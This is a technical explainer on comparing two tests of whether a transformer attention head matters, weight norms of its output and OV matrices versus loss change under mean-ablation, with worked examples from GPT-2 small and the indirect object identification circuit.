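# Mean-ablation loss and weight norm as tests of whether an attention head matters in a transformer

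## What an attention head writes and what it means for it to matter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It has two kinds of layer. MLP layers process each position separately, and attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments below, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

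Researchers who want to reverse-engineer a model need to know which heads matter because they can't study every head with equal care, and engineers who want a smaller model need to know which heads they can delete. Where a head attends is a poor guide to whether it matters. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers removed heads with prominent attention patterns with little effect on performance, while some heads that looked minor turned out to be critical.

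This report covers two other quick tests, weight norm and mean-ablation loss. The weight norm measures the size of the weights a head uses to write its output. Mean-ablation loss measures how much worse the model predicts when we replace that output with its average. The two tests can give different results, and explaining why starts with what a head computes.

### The output of one head

The model keeps one vector per token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. This is the residual stream. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break a head's work into three steps:

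1. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by its value matrix $W_V$, which gives a much shorter value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ (64 numbers in GPT-2 small).
2. At position $i$ it takes a weighted average of the value vectors so far, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1.
3. It multiplies the result by its output weights $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream.

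In one line:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Two other matrices, the query and key matrices, produce the attention weights by scoring how well position $i$ matches each position $j$. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the token "Mary" and 0.1 on the first token of the text, its output is 0.9 times what it would output if it attended only to "Mary", plus 0.1 times what it would output if it attended only to the first token.

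What an attention head would write about a token depends on the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix. In GPT-2 small this matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through the 64-number value vector. One head can therefore write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. Some papers, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), write vectors as rows, so the OV matrix appears there as $W_V W_O$.

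The usual software never computes the heads' outputs separately. It stacks the results $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this comes to the same thing. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\left[\,W_O^1 \;\; W_O^2 \;\cdots\; W_O^H\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

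Both tests depend on this identity. Each head owns a slice of the output matrix, so a researcher can measure that slice on its own, and each head contributes one term to the sum, so a researcher can swap that term and leave the other eleven alone. (GPT-2 also adds a bias vector to the layer's output, which belongs to no head in particular.)

### From the residual stream to the loss

The residual stream begins as an embedding of the token and its position. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all those outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no computation itself, but later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it.

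Before each layer reads the stream, and once more at the end, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division is the only step that can't be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, because the standard deviation changes from token to token. So the influence of a head's vector depends on how large the rest of the stream is. For example, a vector of length 10 has much more influence in a stream of length 20 than in one of length 200.

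After the last LayerNorm, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get probabilities, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

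The cross-entropy loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 5% gives 3.0. GPT-2 small averages about 3.03 nats per token on OpenWebText, an open replication of its training data, judging by a plot in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). Single heads have small effects on this scale. If the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token falls by about 1%.

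### The two tests

The weight norm in its simplest form is the Frobenius norm of the head's output weights, the root of the summed squares of all entries:

$$\lVert W_O^h \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} \left(W_O^h\right)_{ab}^2}$$

(One can take the norm of the OV matrix instead.) The calculation needs no text and no run of the model.

Mean-ablation needs both. Let $\bar h$ be the head's average output over some reference distribution of inputs, and let $L$ be the average loss over the test text. The loss change is

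$$\Delta L_h = L\big(\text{model with } h(x)_i \text{ replaced by } \bar h\big) - L\big(\text{intact model}\big)$$

A positive value means the head helps. Replacing the head's output with its average disrupts the model less than replacing it with zeros, since later layers may depend on the head's typical output as a constant.

The weight norm measures only one factor in the equation for the head's output, $W_O$, and leaves out the value matrix, the attention weights and the text. The loss change depends on all four, and also on what the later layers do with the output. There is no strong reason to expect the two numbers to rank heads in the same order.

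### The IOI task and its heads

Several later experiments use the well-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The mean difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task and gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, but this is a different measure from the 99.3%, which compares the two names.

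Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out the task. It contains 26 heads, numbered by layer and position from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers away from "John", the repeated name. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to the names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. Eight backup name movers contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when the name movers are removed. The remaining heads detect that "John" occurs twice.

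### Direct and total effect

A head can influence a prediction in two ways. Its output stays in the residual stream through to the unembedding, where it raises some logits and lowers others. It also feeds into later heads and MLP layers, changing their outputs.

The direct effect counts only the route straight to the logits. For the logit of token $t$ it is

$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{u_t \cdot h(x)_i}{\sigma}$$

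where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token and $\sigma$ is the final LayerNorm's divisor in the intact run (with LayerNorm's other steps folded into $u_t$). The total effect is the change in the logit when one replaces the head's output and lets every later component recompute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, state the same distinction in the language of causal inference: for the direct effect one changes the head and holds all other components at the values they had in the intact run, and for the total effect one changes the head and holds nothing. Mean-ablation measures a total effect.

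Measuring only direct effects can miss important heads, such as the four S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the IOI logit difference, the heads that stood out were the name movers and the negative name movers, all in the last three layers. But when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had traded roles, the logit difference went from 3.55, favoring "Mary", to −3.16, favoring "John".

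Removing a head can also lower the correct token's logit by less than the head directly contributes to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5. Removing it might lower the logit by only 0.2, because later components change their outputs and make up the other 0.3. Some of this effect can occur even when no components follow the head. Removing the head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow.

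McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of ablating whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later components. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. This result need not hold for single heads, but Rushing and Nanda later found the same kind of compensation when they ablated heads one at a time.

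### Three questions in one

"Does this head matter?" can mean at least three things, and a head can get a different answer to each.

A head can matter by lowering the loss on general text, as head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, does. McDougall and colleagues found that it mainly suppresses naive copying across GPT-2's training distribution. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", copying it from the text. Head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Mean-ablating the head raises the average loss on OpenWebText by something like a hundredth of a nat at most. The effect is very uneven, with half of the head's benefit coming from the 5% of completions where it had the greatest effect.

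It can also mean that the model needs the head for one particular task. On IOI, 10.7 has a negative direct effect on the logit difference, because it suppresses confidently predicted tokens that have already appeared, such as "Mary". Someone who measured 10.7 only on IOI sentences would think it was a defect. Whether the model needs a head also depends on which other heads it has. Kadem and Zheng note that when two heads do the same job, removing either one does little but removing both does a lot. A head can be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates noising, which puts activations from a corrupted input into a normal run to see what breaks, from denoising, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers. In its small example circuit, noising identified a head, a neuron and the input embeddings as necessary,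 while denoising identified only the neuron. Mean-ablation, like noising, tests whether a head is necessary.

Finally, a head can matter in the sense that it takes part in the mechanism the intact model uses. The name movers do this by attending to "Mary" and copying her name into the output. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Judged by that drop alone, the name movers would seem dispensable, even though they produce the answer in the intact model.

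This last question is the hardest to settle. Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a proposed circuit. It should perform about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out (faithfulness). It should still behave like the whole model when the same heads are removed from both (completeness). Each of its heads should make a real difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed (minimality), so that redundant heads can still count. Their own circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and every head in it passed the minimality check with an effect of at least 1%. It did less well on completeness. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as large as the original effect. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends similarly varied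 evidence: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the circuit.

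## Measuring a head's weight norm

Computing a weight norm requires no text, so the result has no sampling noise, and a laptop can score every head in GPT-2 small in seconds. Engineers use weight size as a first guide to what they can prune, and interpretability researchers use it to shortlist heads before running experiments.

The simplest measure, the Frobenius norm of $W_O$, can be very different for the same head in two copies of a model that compute exactly the same function. The procedure below fixes most of this problem by measuring $W_O$ and the weights used with it together.

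### The procedure

The equation for a head's output given earlier left out LayerNorm and the value bias, a constant vector $b_V$ that GPT-2 adds to every value vector. Write $\hat x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ after LayerNorm's subtraction and division, $\gamma$ for LayerNorm's learned scale (its gain) and $\beta$ for its learned shift. The head's value vector is

$$v_j = W_V(\gamma \odot \hat x_j + \beta) + b_V$$

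where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The measurement then takes four steps.

1. Cut out the head's slices. In GPT-2 small, $W_O$ is 768 by 64 and $W_V$ is 64 by 768. Check how the software stores them. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores both matrices transposed, so a head's slice of the output matrix is a block of 64 rows instead of 64 columns. The full output matrix is square, so cutting it the wrong way raises no error and returns a block that mixes all twelve heads.
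2. Fold the gain and shift into the value weights: $\tilde W_V = W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and $\tilde b_V = W_V\beta + b_V$. The value vector is now $\tilde W_V \hat x_j + \tilde b_V$, with no separate gain.
3. Subtract from each column of $W_O$ its mean, because every later LayerNorm discards that part of the output anyway. Do the same for each row of $\tilde W_V$, since the entries of $\hat x_j$ already sum to zero. Skip this step for models with RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean.
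4. Compute the norm of the product $W_O\tilde W_V$ and compare heads within the same layer.

Steps 2 and 3 change how one writes the model down but not what it computes.

Step 2 matters because the gain can hold part of a layer's scale. Doubling $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and halving the layer's query, key and value matrices leaves the model's computation unchanged but halves the norm of every $W_V$ in the layer. Training may move some scale from the matrices to the gain in this way. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) attributes the large outputs of later layers mostly to the gain, on the grounds that training penalises large weight matrices.

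### Why the norm of $W_O$ alone can mislead

No other part of the model reads a head's value vectors. The head can therefore hold them in any coordinates, as long as $W_O$ undoes the choice. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$ and replace

$$W_V \to M W_V, \qquad b_V \to M b_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O M^{-1}$$

For a token's LayerNorm output $y$, the head now writes

$$W_O M^{-1}(M W_V\, y + M b_V) = W_O W_V\, y + W_O b_V$$

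which is what it wrote before. The attention weights come from the query and key matrices, so they don't change either. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma and concludes that the attention output can identify only the product of the value and output weights, never the two separately. A survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), lists one such freedom for every head, so each head can have its own $M$.

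The simplest case divides the value weights and value bias by ten and multiplies $W_O$ by ten. Here is what happens to an invented head:

| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of $W_V$ | 8 | 0.8 |
| Norm of $W_O$ | 8 | 80 |
| Length of a value vector | 5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the head's output | 6 | 6 |
| Loss change under mean-ablation | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The value vectors shrink to a tenth, so their weighted average does too, and the larger $W_O$ makes up the difference. The head's output is the same on every input, which means its average is the same, so mean-ablation gives the same loss change. The intact model's loss doesn't move either. (The bias has to shrink along with the weights. If it didn't, the constant $W_O b_V$ would come out ten times too large.)

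A rotation $M$ does not change the norm; only stretching or shrinking does. Because each head has its own factor, stretching can put the heads of a layer in any order by norm.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a similar result for gradient-based scores, which some engineers use to choose heads for pruning. He rescaled the query and key matrices of an ELECTRA text classifier without changing its predictions. This changed 4 of the 22 heads that the gradient ranking selected for pruning. One pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. Kim didn't test weight norms, but a pruning rule based on the norm of $W_O$ has the same weakness.

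This rescaling can happen unintentionally. Kim points out that some quantization methods, which store weights in fewer bits, first move scale from one matrix to its neighbour. A weight norm measured after this step partly reflects the quantization tool's rescaling.

### How far weight decay fixes the scale

Most training runs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the invented example, that sum is $8^2 + 8^2 = 128$ for the original head and $80^2 + 0.8^2 \approx 6401$ for the rescaled one. Both heads compute the same function, so weight decay pushes toward the version with two equal norms.

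A short calculation shows how fast this happens under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Leave out the bias and let $G$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_O W_V$. With decay strength $\lambda$, the weights follow

$$\dot W_O = -G W_V^\top - \lambda W_O, \qquad \dot W_V = -W_O^\top G - \lambda W_V$$

Let $D = W_O^\top W_O - W_V W_V^\top$ measure how far the two matrices are out of balance. When one differentiates $D$, the terms with $G$ cancel and leave

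$$\dot D = -2\lambda D$$

Without decay, $D$ never changes, so the head keeps its initial imbalance. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) uses a two-layer linear network with the same conserved quantities as an example. With decay, the imbalance shrinks exponentially.

Real training uses the AdamW optimizer, for which this calculation isn't exact. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, checked whether it holds anyway. In a two-layer transformer trained on a recall task, the imbalance fell close to zero, and it fell faster with stronger decay. In the first head of each layer of LLaMA 2 7B, the rows of $W_V$ mostly had the same length as the matching columns of $W_O$, as balance requires.

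Kim found that balancing the paired projection matrices in eight public models took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. If value and output weights are no further out of balance than this, the error in the norm of $W_O$ is less than a fifth. An error of that size could reverse the order of two heads with similar norms, but it wouldn't move a head from the top of its layer's ranking to the bottom.

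Kobayashi and colleagues' results imply that when the balance is exact, $\lVert W_O\rVert_F^2$ equals the sum of the singular values of $W_O W_V$. The norm of $W_O$ then depends only on the OV matrix. It still does not account for the LayerNorm gain, which many training runs exempt from weight decay.

### Heads that share value weights

In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use, several heads share one value matrix while each keeps its own query matrix and $W_O$. This limits the freedom to rescale, because a change to the shared $W_V$ affects every head in the group. For this reason, *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to quantize, has to use one rotation per group.

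If four heads share a value matrix, dividing it by ten and multiplying each head's $W_O$ by ten to compensate raises all four $W_O$ norms tenfold and keeps their order the same. Scaling the dimensions of the value vectors by different amounts can change the order. Suppose two heads share value vectors with two entries. The columns of the first head's $W_O$ have lengths 3 and 1, for a norm of 3.2, and the second head's have lengths 1 and 2, for a norm of 2.2. If we divide the second entry of every value vector by 5 and multiply the second column of both $W_O$ matrices by 5, the first head's norm becomes 5.8 and the second head's becomes 10.

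Weight decay also works on the group as a whole. Repeating the calculation above for a shared $W_V$ gives the balance condition

$$\sum_{q} (W_O^q)^\top W_O^q = W_V W_V^\top$$

where $q$ runs over the heads in the group. One head can have a large $W_O$ and another a small one, and both can stay that way. Those differences are real, since all the heads in the group read the same value vectors.

### Norms of the OV matrix

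Measuring the norm of the product $\tilde W_{OV} = W_O \tilde W_V$ avoids the rescaling problem, because $M$ cancels. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which compares separately trained models, uses this product without the gain folded in as the canonical description of what a head writes.

The singular value decomposition splits the product into at most 64 simple channels:

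$$\tilde W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k w_k^\top$$

Channel $k$ measures how much of the input lies along the direction $w_k$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_k$, and writes the result along the direction $u_k$. By convention $s_1$ is the largest. The Frobenius norm of the OV matrix is $\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$.

The squares $s_k^2$ are the eigenvalues of the product of two 64-by-64 matrices, $W_O^\top W_O$ and $\tilde W_V \tilde W_V^\top$, so we can compute them without building the full 768-by-768 matrix.

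The different norms can give very different results. In an invented example, two heads have balanced weights and a gain of 1. Head A has one singular value of 8 and the rest are zero. Head B has 64 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of $W_O$ | 2.8 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm of the OV matrix | 8 | 8 |
| Largest singular value | 8 | 1 |

Head A writes a large output for one feature of its input and ignores the rest, while head B copies 64 features at moderate strength. The norm of $W_O$ is larger for B, the largest singular value is higher for A, and the Frobenius norm of the OV matrix is the same for both.

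Trained heads seem to be closer to B, though the evidence is mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In a model with 125 million parameters, weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, noticeably lowered this share compared with no decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*) repeated the test on 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and found that the value-output product stayed close to full rank at 0.1, and even at 1.0. Reporting both $s_1$ and the Frobenius norm makes sense, as does checking all the singular values of any head that ranks very differently on the two.

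### A limit on the length of the output

The largest singular value puts a hard limit on how long a head's output can be. The attention weights sum to 1, so the bias comes out of the weighted average as a constant:

$$h(x)_i = \tilde W_{OV}\, m_i + W_O \tilde b_V, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,\hat x_j$$

LayerNorm fixes the length of each $\hat x_j$ at about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small that is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. A weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, so $m_i$ is no longer than $\sqrt d$ either. Since a matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value,

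$$\lVert h(x)_i \rVert \;\le\; s_1\sqrt d + \lVert W_O \tilde b_V\rVert$$

Mean-ablation keeps the constant part of the output. It changes the output by $\tilde W_{OV}(m_i - \bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the average of $m_i$ over the reference distribution. Both $m_i$ and $\bar m$ have norm at most $\sqrt d$, so the change has norm at most $2 s_1 \sqrt d$. Mean-ablating a head with a small enough $s_1$ therefore can't change the residual stream much.

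A large $s_1$ does not guarantee a large output. To reach the limit, a head would have to attend only to tokens whose normalised vectors point exactly along $w_1$. The Frobenius norm describes a more ordinary case. If the head attends to a single token whose vector has a random direction, the root-mean-square length of the output, apart from the constant, is almost exactly $\lVert\tilde W_{OV}\rVert_F$. This is 8 for both heads, while the limit is 222 for head A and 28 for head B.

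Real inputs aren't random, and this affects the length of a layer's output. In 2023, researchers applied the OV matrices of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, to random vectors. The summed output of a layer's 25 heads was about five times as long as the layer's real output.

### What weight norms leave out

None of the norms above depends on the attention pattern. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens whose vectors are roughly at right angles, $m_i$ is a quarter as long as it would be for a single token. A head can also put most of its attention on a token whose vector adds very little to its output.

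The norms also don't depend on the inputs the head receives. The head might respond most strongly to a direction that rarely appears in the tokens it attends to. Its norm is the same whether the model processes English prose or computer code, although the head might be active on only one of them.

A weight norm also doesn't measure whether a head's output varies. If a head writes a long vector that is nearly identical at every position, mean-ablation replaces it with almost the same vector, so the loss barely changes.

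Finally, a norm doesn't reflect what later layers do with the output. Elhage and colleagues describe how much one layer reads of what an earlier layer wrote using "virtual weights", the product of the later layer's input weights and the earlier layer's output weights. If this product is close to zero for a head and a later layer, even a large output from the head affects that layer only by changing LayerNorm's divisor. A norm also doesn't depend on the output's sign. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads erase information by reading it from the residual stream and writing its negative, and such a head could have the same norm as one that copies the information.

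These gaps leave room for heads with large norms and little effect on the loss, and researchers have found such heads.

### Why equal norms mean different things at different depths

Because of LayerNorm, the length of a head's output matters only relative to the length of the residual stream it is added to. Multiplying the embeddings and every layer's output by ten would raise every head's OV norm tenfold without changing the model's predictions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise notes that in models that normalise before each layer, the next layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length.

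The stream's norm also grows through the model. According to measurements from 2023, it grows by about 4.5% a layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, a factor of about 4.9 in total. A vector of length 10 written at layer 41 is therefore about a fifth as large, relative to the stream, as a vector of the same length written at layer 5.

Later measurements found that the residual stream grew faster in other models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth of 11.1% per layer for GPT-2 small, 7.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 32.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analysed, the stream grew by factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4, respectively. The per-layer rates are rough, since 11.1% compounded over all 12 layers of GPT-2 small gives a factor of 3.5, not 4.3.

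A simple model shows why later layers need to write longer vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces* treats the layers' outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. After $L$ layers their sum has a length of about $\sqrt L$, or 6 after 36 layers, and the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. LayerNorm gives every layer inputs of the same length, so the extra length has to come from larger weights or a larger gain. In GPT2-XL, the Frobenius norms of the OV matrices grew with depth, at about the same rate as the attention layers' outputs. Ranking all the heads in a model by raw norm therefore tends to put late heads at the top, because the residual stream they write to is longer.

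Later layers' outputs don't always grow in proportion to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model and stayed much lower in the later layers, except for the last few. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats the stream's growth as a design fault that makes later layers less effective. In its experiments, the stream's norm in standard models was up to 120 times as large as in a redesigned version.

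Depth matters less for the direct effect. If an early head and a late head write the same vector, their direct contributions to the logits are equal, because the final LayerNorm divides both by the same number. But the early head's vector is larger relative to the residual stream when the next layers read it, and more layers can respond to it.

One can correct for depth by dividing each head's norm by the average standard deviation of the stream where the head's output joins it. A single number per layer is a fairly good summary in GPT-2. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, briefly retraining the model as they went. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only about 0.03 nats. But the divisor varies by position and is consistently larger at the first token. Measuring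 the average also means running the model on text, which gives up the main advantage of a weight norm. Comparing heads only within a layer makes the correction unnecessary, since they all write to the stream at the same point.

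## Measuring the loss change from mean-ablating a head

Mean-ablating a head takes far more compute than calculating its weight norm because it requires running the whole model. Scoring every head in GPT-2 small takes one run of the intact model over the evaluation text and 144 runs with one head ablated in each. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all in models of at most six layers. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, since a larger model has more heads and each run takes more compute. By that estimate, scoring every head in a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute.

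### The procedure

For one head, the measurement takes six steps.

1. Choose the evaluation text, on which to measure the loss, and the reference distribution, over which to average the head's output. To find out whether a head matters on general text, take two separate samples of text like the model's training data.
2. Run the intact model on the reference text and average the head's result $r$, the vector that it passes to $W_O$. Call the average $\bar r$.
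3. Run the intact model on the evaluation text and save the loss at every token.
4. Run it on the same text again. At every position, overwrite the head's slice of the stacked results with $\bar r$, just before the large output matrix mixes the heads. Let all later layers recompute.
5. Subtract the intact loss from the ablated loss at each token and average the differences.
6. Attach a confidence interval that treats each document as one observation.

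Step 4 has the same effect as replacing the head's output $h$ with its average $\bar h$. Because $W_O$ is linear, the average of $W_O r$ is $W_O \bar r$.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies much the same method to sets of heads. It inserts the mean activation just before the output projection, at all positions, and measures the loss on 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

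### Choosing the average

The loss change depends on what text the average comes from. When the same study tested its models on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt, it used a different average, taken at the last token of prompts from 29 training tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that advance ordered sequences such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", averages over the batch of text the model is processing. This avoids a separate run, but the replacement changes from batch to batch, and in a small batch the output being replaced makes up a noticeable share of the average.

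One can average over all positions together or compute a separate average for each position. Suppose every text begins with the same start token. At that first position a head can attend only to the start token, so its output there is identical in every text. A per-position average leaves that output exactly as it was, while an overall average replaces it with the head's typical output from elsewhere in the text. In general, the per-position version removes less. The squared distance from the overall average splits into two parts:

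$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2 = \mathbb E\,\lVert h_i - \bar h_i\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\,\lVert \bar h_i - \bar h\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the average output at position $i$. Per-position ablation removes only the first part. It also needs more text, because 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens give about a million outputs for the overall average but only 1,000 for the average at each position.

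Per-position averages work best when each position plays the same role in every text, as in sentences built from one template. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tried them on competition mathematics problems, which vary widely in length and content. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they mean-ablated five heads from its reasoning circuit and, separately, five from the base model's circuit. Each ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the two groups. Park and colleagues attributed this to the reference distribution and used zero-ablation instead. But the two groups may matter about equally, and the pilot was too small to rule this out.

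### Intervening before the heads mix

Researchers usually carry out step 4 with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever data enters or leaves a layer. The hook belongs on the input of the output projection, where GPT-2 small still keeps each head's 64 numbers separate. The attention layer's output also has 768 numbers, but each one combines contributions from all twelve heads. Overwriting 64 of them would alter every head's contribution without raising an error.

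Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. The study used only zero-ablation, but a misplaced hook overwrites the wrong numbers whether it replaces them with zeros or means.

Each example in the copying task gave four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, using half to choose heads and half to measure their effects. A head's effect was the drop in the log-probability of the right word when the head was mean-ablated, which equals the rise in loss on that word.

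Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap in the top five.

A few quick tests catch this kind of error. Huang's code checks that the hook changes only the requested slice of the projection's input, and that removing the hook restores the model's original output exactly. For mean-ablation, another useful check is that overwriting a slice with its own current value should not change the loss.

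### What mean-ablation removes

Write the head's output as its average plus a deviation:

$$h(x)_i = \bar h + \delta(x)_i$$

Mean-ablation removes $\delta$ but keeps $\bar h$, while zero-ablation removes both. Park and colleagues point out that the two methods therefore test different notions of importance. Mean-ablation measures how much the model's loss changes when the head can no longer respond to its input.

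Over the reference distribution $\delta$ averages to zero, so

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar h\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

If a head's output has a root-mean-square length of 10 and its average output has length 9.9, the deviation from that average has a root-mean-square length of $\sqrt{100 - 98} \approx 1.4$. Mean-ablating the head therefore changes the residual stream by only about a seventh of the output's root-mean-square length.

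Mean-ablation ignores the constant part of a head's output, which is an advantage in models with bias vectors, like GPT-2. Suppose we add any vector $c$ to a head's value bias and subtract $W_O c$ from the attention layer's output bias. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output changes by $W_O c$ at every position, and the new output bias cancels this change. The model computes the same function, but the head's output norm changes, and so does its loss change under zero-ablation. Its loss change under mean-ablation stays the same because $\delta$ is the same.

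### Estimating the loss change from the gradient and curvature

To see which deviations cost the most to remove, treat the loss $\ell$ on a text as a function of the head's output and expand it around the actual output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and $\nabla^2\ell$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. (With several positions, stack the outputs into one long vector.) Mean-ablation moves the output from $h$ to $h - \delta$, so to second order

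$$\Delta L_h \approx \mathbb E\left[-\,g\cdot\delta\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\delta^\top(\nabla^2\ell)\,\delta\right]$$

The first term is positive when the deviation tends to point in a direction that lowers the loss. If the deviation is at right angles to the gradient, this term is zero however long $\delta$ is. The second term depends on how sharply the loss curves along the deviation. Removing a long deviation in a flat direction can raise the loss less than removing a short one in a steep direction.

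Both terms have a simple form for a head that affects only the logits, in a model without LayerNorm. Let $z_t$ be the amount that the deviation adds to the logit of token $t$, let $p_t$ be the model's probability for that token, and let $y$ be the token that came next. Then

$$-\,g\cdot\delta = z_y - \sum_t p_t z_t, \qquad \delta^\top(\nabla^2\ell)\,\delta = \sum_t p_t\,(z_t - \bar z)^2$$

with $\bar z = \sum_t p_t z_t$. The gradient term is how much more the deviation raised the right token's logit than it raised logits on average. The curvature term is the variance of the logit changes under the model's own predictions. If the deviation adds the same amount to every logit, both are zero.

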